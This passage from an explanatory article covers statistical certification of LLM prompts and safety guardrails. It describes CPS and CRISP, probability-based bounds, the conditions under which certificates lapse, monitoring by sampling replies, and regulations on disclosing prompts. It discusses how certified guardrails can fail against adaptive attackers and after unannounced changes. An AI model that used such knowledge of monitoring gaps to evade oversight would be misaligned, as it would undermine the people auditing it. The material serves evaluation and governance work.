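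3. Among the prompts whose bound is no higher than α, it selects the one that lets through the most harmless requests. If no prompt qualifies, it selects none.

CPS fails if GEPA writes no suitable prompt. The second method, CRISP, therefore uses certification results to guide further rewriting. Normally that would turn the certification examples into a second development set, so CRISP restricts the information the search receives from them.

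For each new prompt, CRISP first calculates a bound from the training examples. If this exceeds α, it rejects the prompt without using the certification examples. Otherwise, it compares the training bound with the certification bound. If the training bound is more conservative, the program reports it, and the only new information the search gets is that the check succeeded. If not, the program reports a coarsely rounded result and records a failure. Each further check has to meet a stricter standard, and the search stops when the program can no longer give a valid answer.

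Jawad and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets of attacks, including attempts to extract a system prompt. They report that the certified prompts consistently stayed within the limit on held-out examples, and that looser limits let more harmless requests through. The guarantee applies only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the certification examples.

### A bound based on the probability of the text

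Fresh labelled examples can be scarce. A different kind of bound uses the search's own examples and adds a safety margin that depends on the text. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, calculated the margin from the probability P that a language model gives the text. A simple version of the argument has three steps:

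1. For one text fixed in advance, the chance that its error rate on n examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²).
2. Before anyone looks at the examples, divide the permitted failure probability δ among all possible texts in proportion to P. Since the probabilities add up to at most 1, the shares add up to at most δ.
3. For each text, find the ε at which e^(−2nε²) equals its share, δP.

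The solution is

ε = √( (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, no text's true error exceeds its training error by more than its own ε, so the bound holds for whichever text the search selects. Akinwande and colleagues' formula has the same structure but gives a slightly larger margin, because it adds ln n + 2 to the numerator and divides by 2n − 1.

The table shows how length affects the margin to add to the training error at 95% confidence. It includes two prompts from *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) that asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify hate speech. The short prompt is "Is this hate speech?" The long one is a 30-word question about hatred or prejudice towards a group, with a list of characteristics and a condition about intent. The last row is a skill of 1,995 tokens, the longest that Yang and colleagues describe in detail. Its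 margin is based on the made-up assumption that a language model gives each token a probability of 1/20.

| Text | ln(1/P) | 160 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 17.4 | 25 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| 30-word question | 83.3 | 52 | 21 | 7 |
| Skill of 1,995 tokens | 5,976 | Over 100 | Over 100 | 55 |

A margin over 100 points is useless to the inspector, since no error rate can exceed 100%. She would need about 300,000 examples to bring the skill's margin down to 10 points.

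Short text and predictable text both have an advantage, because every extra token multiplies P by a number below 1, and that number is closer to 1 when the token is more predictable. P also depends on the context that precedes the text. For the hand-written prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?", ln(1/P) was 39.6 with nothing before it and 26.9 after an introduction to the task. The developer has to choose that introduction without using the examples that the bound will be based on.

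Even for a short text, fresh examples give a tighter bound on the error rate than training examples do. The four-word question had an error rate of 13.1% on 160 training examples, so the simple formula bounds its true error at about 38%. With the same number of mistakes on 160 fresh examples, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be about 18%. The question's measured error on test data was 11.2%.

Madras and colleagues used a different version of the bound and report 46.8% for this prompt at 90% confidence. Their printed formula gives that figure only if one leaves out a factor of 2 in the last term. With the factor included, the bound is about 61%, a higher error rate than guessing would give on a yes-or-no question.

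Akinwande and colleagues had more data and got much tighter bounds. They used CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class. Their program wrote the descriptions one token at a time, always adding the token that most improved training accuracy. On a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the program's descriptions had a test error of 2.8% and a bound of 6.3%, compared with 4.0% and 7.8% for hand-written descriptions. With only 20 pictures per class, the program's test error rose to 13.8% and its bound to 63.4%.

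These bounds also assume that CLIP's training data did not include the pictures used in the search. Akinwande and colleagues could not verify this because the data are not public. The same doubt applies to any certificate based on a closed model's results on a public benchmark.

### A certificate for unreadable text

The formula uses only the text's training error and its probability, neither of which shows whether a person understands the text. When Akinwande and colleagues made their program favour probable tokens, the bounds tightened, but the descriptions did not become much more coherent.

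A short jumble can even get a smaller margin than a clear sentence. If all strings of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 are equally likely, ln(1/P) for each is 5 × ln 50,000, or about 54. For the clear 30-word question about hate speech, it is 83. A five-token pseudoprompt as accurate as that question would therefore have the better bound.

The same mathematics works for changes to weights. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned models that judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe. They allowed so few adjustments, and rounded them so coarsely, that a change to an eight-billion-parameter model could fit into 80 bits. In their formula, an 80-bit change has a penalty equivalent to ln(1/P) of about 63, again less than the 30-word question's, although a person could not read any of the change as an instruction.

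This kind of certificate favours small changes, and a change to the weights that consists of a few rounded numbers can be smaller than a page of English. The certificate therefore gives no reason to prefer text to weights as such.

### What ends a certificate

A certificate lasts until one of its conditions changes, which may happen the next day. Lamb and colleagues require the chatbot's weights, its method of choosing words, its system prompt and the distribution of requests to stay the same. Zollo and colleagues say their method works with a hosted model only if the provider does not modify the model without the developer's knowledge.

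The certificate ends when the model is updated to a new version, because a prompt that helps one model can have no effect on another or make it perform worse. The inspector has no tests of how the new version responds to this rule, even though that version may well be better on average.

Editing even one line of the instructions also invalidates a certificate, because a short edit can have a large effect. An optimiser that keeps running after deployment therefore invalidates the certificate every time it accepts an edit.

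Settings outside the text matter as well. Someone who lowered the output limit to save money could bring back the unreadable responses from Han and Kim's study without changing the prompt. Randomness settings also matter, because Jawad and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same request.

Inputs can change while the system stays the same. Zollo and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to summarise this season's clinical notes but has scored summaries only for older notes from another hospital. Their correction for such cases trains a program to distinguish old inputs from new ones, uses it to select old examples that resemble the new inputs, and widens the bound to allow for errors in the selection. It requires a sample of the new inputs, though not scores for them, and assumes that any given input would get the same range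 of scores as before.

They tested the correction by moving from ordinary chatbot requests to deliberately harmful ones. The uncorrected bound on median toxicity failed because it was 0.00078, slightly below the actual value of 0.00083. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was almost 19 times the actual value.

Attackers are harder to cover because they respond to the system. Zollo and colleagues point out that a distribution of attacks that people could easily anticipate would hardly be adversarial. Certifying a guardrail on last month's attacks doesn't guarantee that it will stop someone who studies what it blocks and invents a new method.

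A certificate can also lapse even if nobody changes the system it covers. Lamb and colleagues certify a judge on the replies of a particular chatbot. If an optimiser rewrites the chatbot's prompt, the judge receives different replies and needs a new certificate.

The inspector can detect unannounced changes by continuing to test a random sample of replies after deployment. If the violation rate rises to 1%, a sample of 100 replies a day has a 63% chance of containing a violation on the first day, and a 95% chance by the end of the third. By then, a chatbot that answers 10,000 relevant requests a day would have broken the rule about 300 times.

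### Rules that ask for the prompt

Governments have begun to treat system prompts as something officials or evaluators should be able to inspect. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) compared this approach with the research on what such instructions achieve. They narrowed 923 records to 287 papers from 2022 to 2025, extracted each paper's claims about system prompts and other persistent instructions, and sorted the claims by goal.

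Six of the goals concern the AI system: alignment, accessibility, adaptability, performance, stability and security. The other two concern how people write and audit the prompts. For every goal, Neumann and colleagues found papers that claim instructions can help achieve it and papers that report obstacles. On stability, for instance, some papers report that giving instructions explicit priorities keeps behaviour consistent, while others report models that followed a lower-priority instruction more reliably than a higher-priority one. On auditing, several papers warn that frequent edits make it hard to reconstruct which prompt was active at a given time.

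The review collects claims without testing them, so it shows that researchers disagree, but not how often instructions fail or which papers are right. Some of the disagreement may arise because the papers studied different models and tasks.

Neumann and colleagues then examined two policy frameworks, as they stood in early 2026. US Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A vendor can show that it meets the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. A follow-up memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 requires at least basic documentation, such as a model card, and lets agencies request more under four headings: training, evaluations, controls added by an organisation, and changes by third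 parties.

System prompts appear under all of these headings except evaluations. Neumann and colleagues infer from this that reading the prompt is assumed to be enough. That goes a little far, because an agency can also request evaluations, which could cover the model with its prompt. Their stronger point is that the framework doesn't clearly require anyone to test what a disclosed prompt does.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary guide to obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to advanced models that could pose systemic risks. It calls for a specification of the model's intended principles, their priorities, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt. Evaluators receive this specification, so they can compare it with the model's behaviour. But the Code does not require a record of prompt versions or a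 new evaluation when the prompt changes, so even an accurate evaluation could concern a prompt that the provider replaced a week later.

The Code also does not address prompts that have several layers. A model provider may write instructions that take priority over a shop's, and the shop may never see them. If the provider edits its layer, the certificate for the shop's chatbot lapses without the shop's knowledge.

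Neumann and colleagues warn that rules like these can create a "false sense of control". Officials may believe they have dealt with a risk just because the prompt contains the right sentence. For instance, the prompt for Nepal and colleagues' career chatbot included an instruction to challenge people, which the chatbot hardly ever followed. Neumann and colleagues recommend combining disclosure with targeted evaluations, testing the layers together, and recording each version with the reasons for the change.

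### Approving a procedure for changes

If every edit ends the certificate, a regulator or company could approve the procedure for making edits instead of each new text. Organisations already use such change controls for other software. In a policy document from Neumann and colleagues' study, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency plans to apply them to models, prompts and datasets in a trial that uses language models to evaluate procurement applications.

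US medical-device rules include a procedure for repeated updates to AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration along with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan needs a new review.

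A similar plan for the shop's chatbot might let the optimiser rewrite advice about products and tone, but not the rule about refunds. It would fix the model version and settings, and limit the prompt's length. Each new prompt would have to pass tests on fresh requests, including tests of rules that the score doesn't measure. The plan would also specify who can withdraw a prompt and how quickly the old one returns.

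With weekly updates and a violation limit of 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 clean tests per version, or 156,000 a year. Each certificate would have 95% confidence, so if all 52 versions exceeded the limit, two or three would pass by luck on average. To be 95% confident that no such version passes during the year, the shop would need about 6,900 clean tests per version, or roughly 360,000 a year. A program could check the refund date in that many replies, but people could not judge that many for tone, so a rule about tone would need a looser limit or less frequent updates.

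The plan also has to cover failed tests. If the optimiser makes a small edit after each failure and retries on the same requests, it will eventually pass by luck. The shop would need new requests for every attempt, or a method like CRISP that restricts what the optimiser learns from reused requests.

Under such a plan, nobody has to approve every sentence. An auditor can compare the old and new files to confirm that the optimiser changed only the permitted passages. The auditor would still need to test the refund rule, because new advice about being generous to unhappy customers could change how the model applies it even if its wording stays the same.
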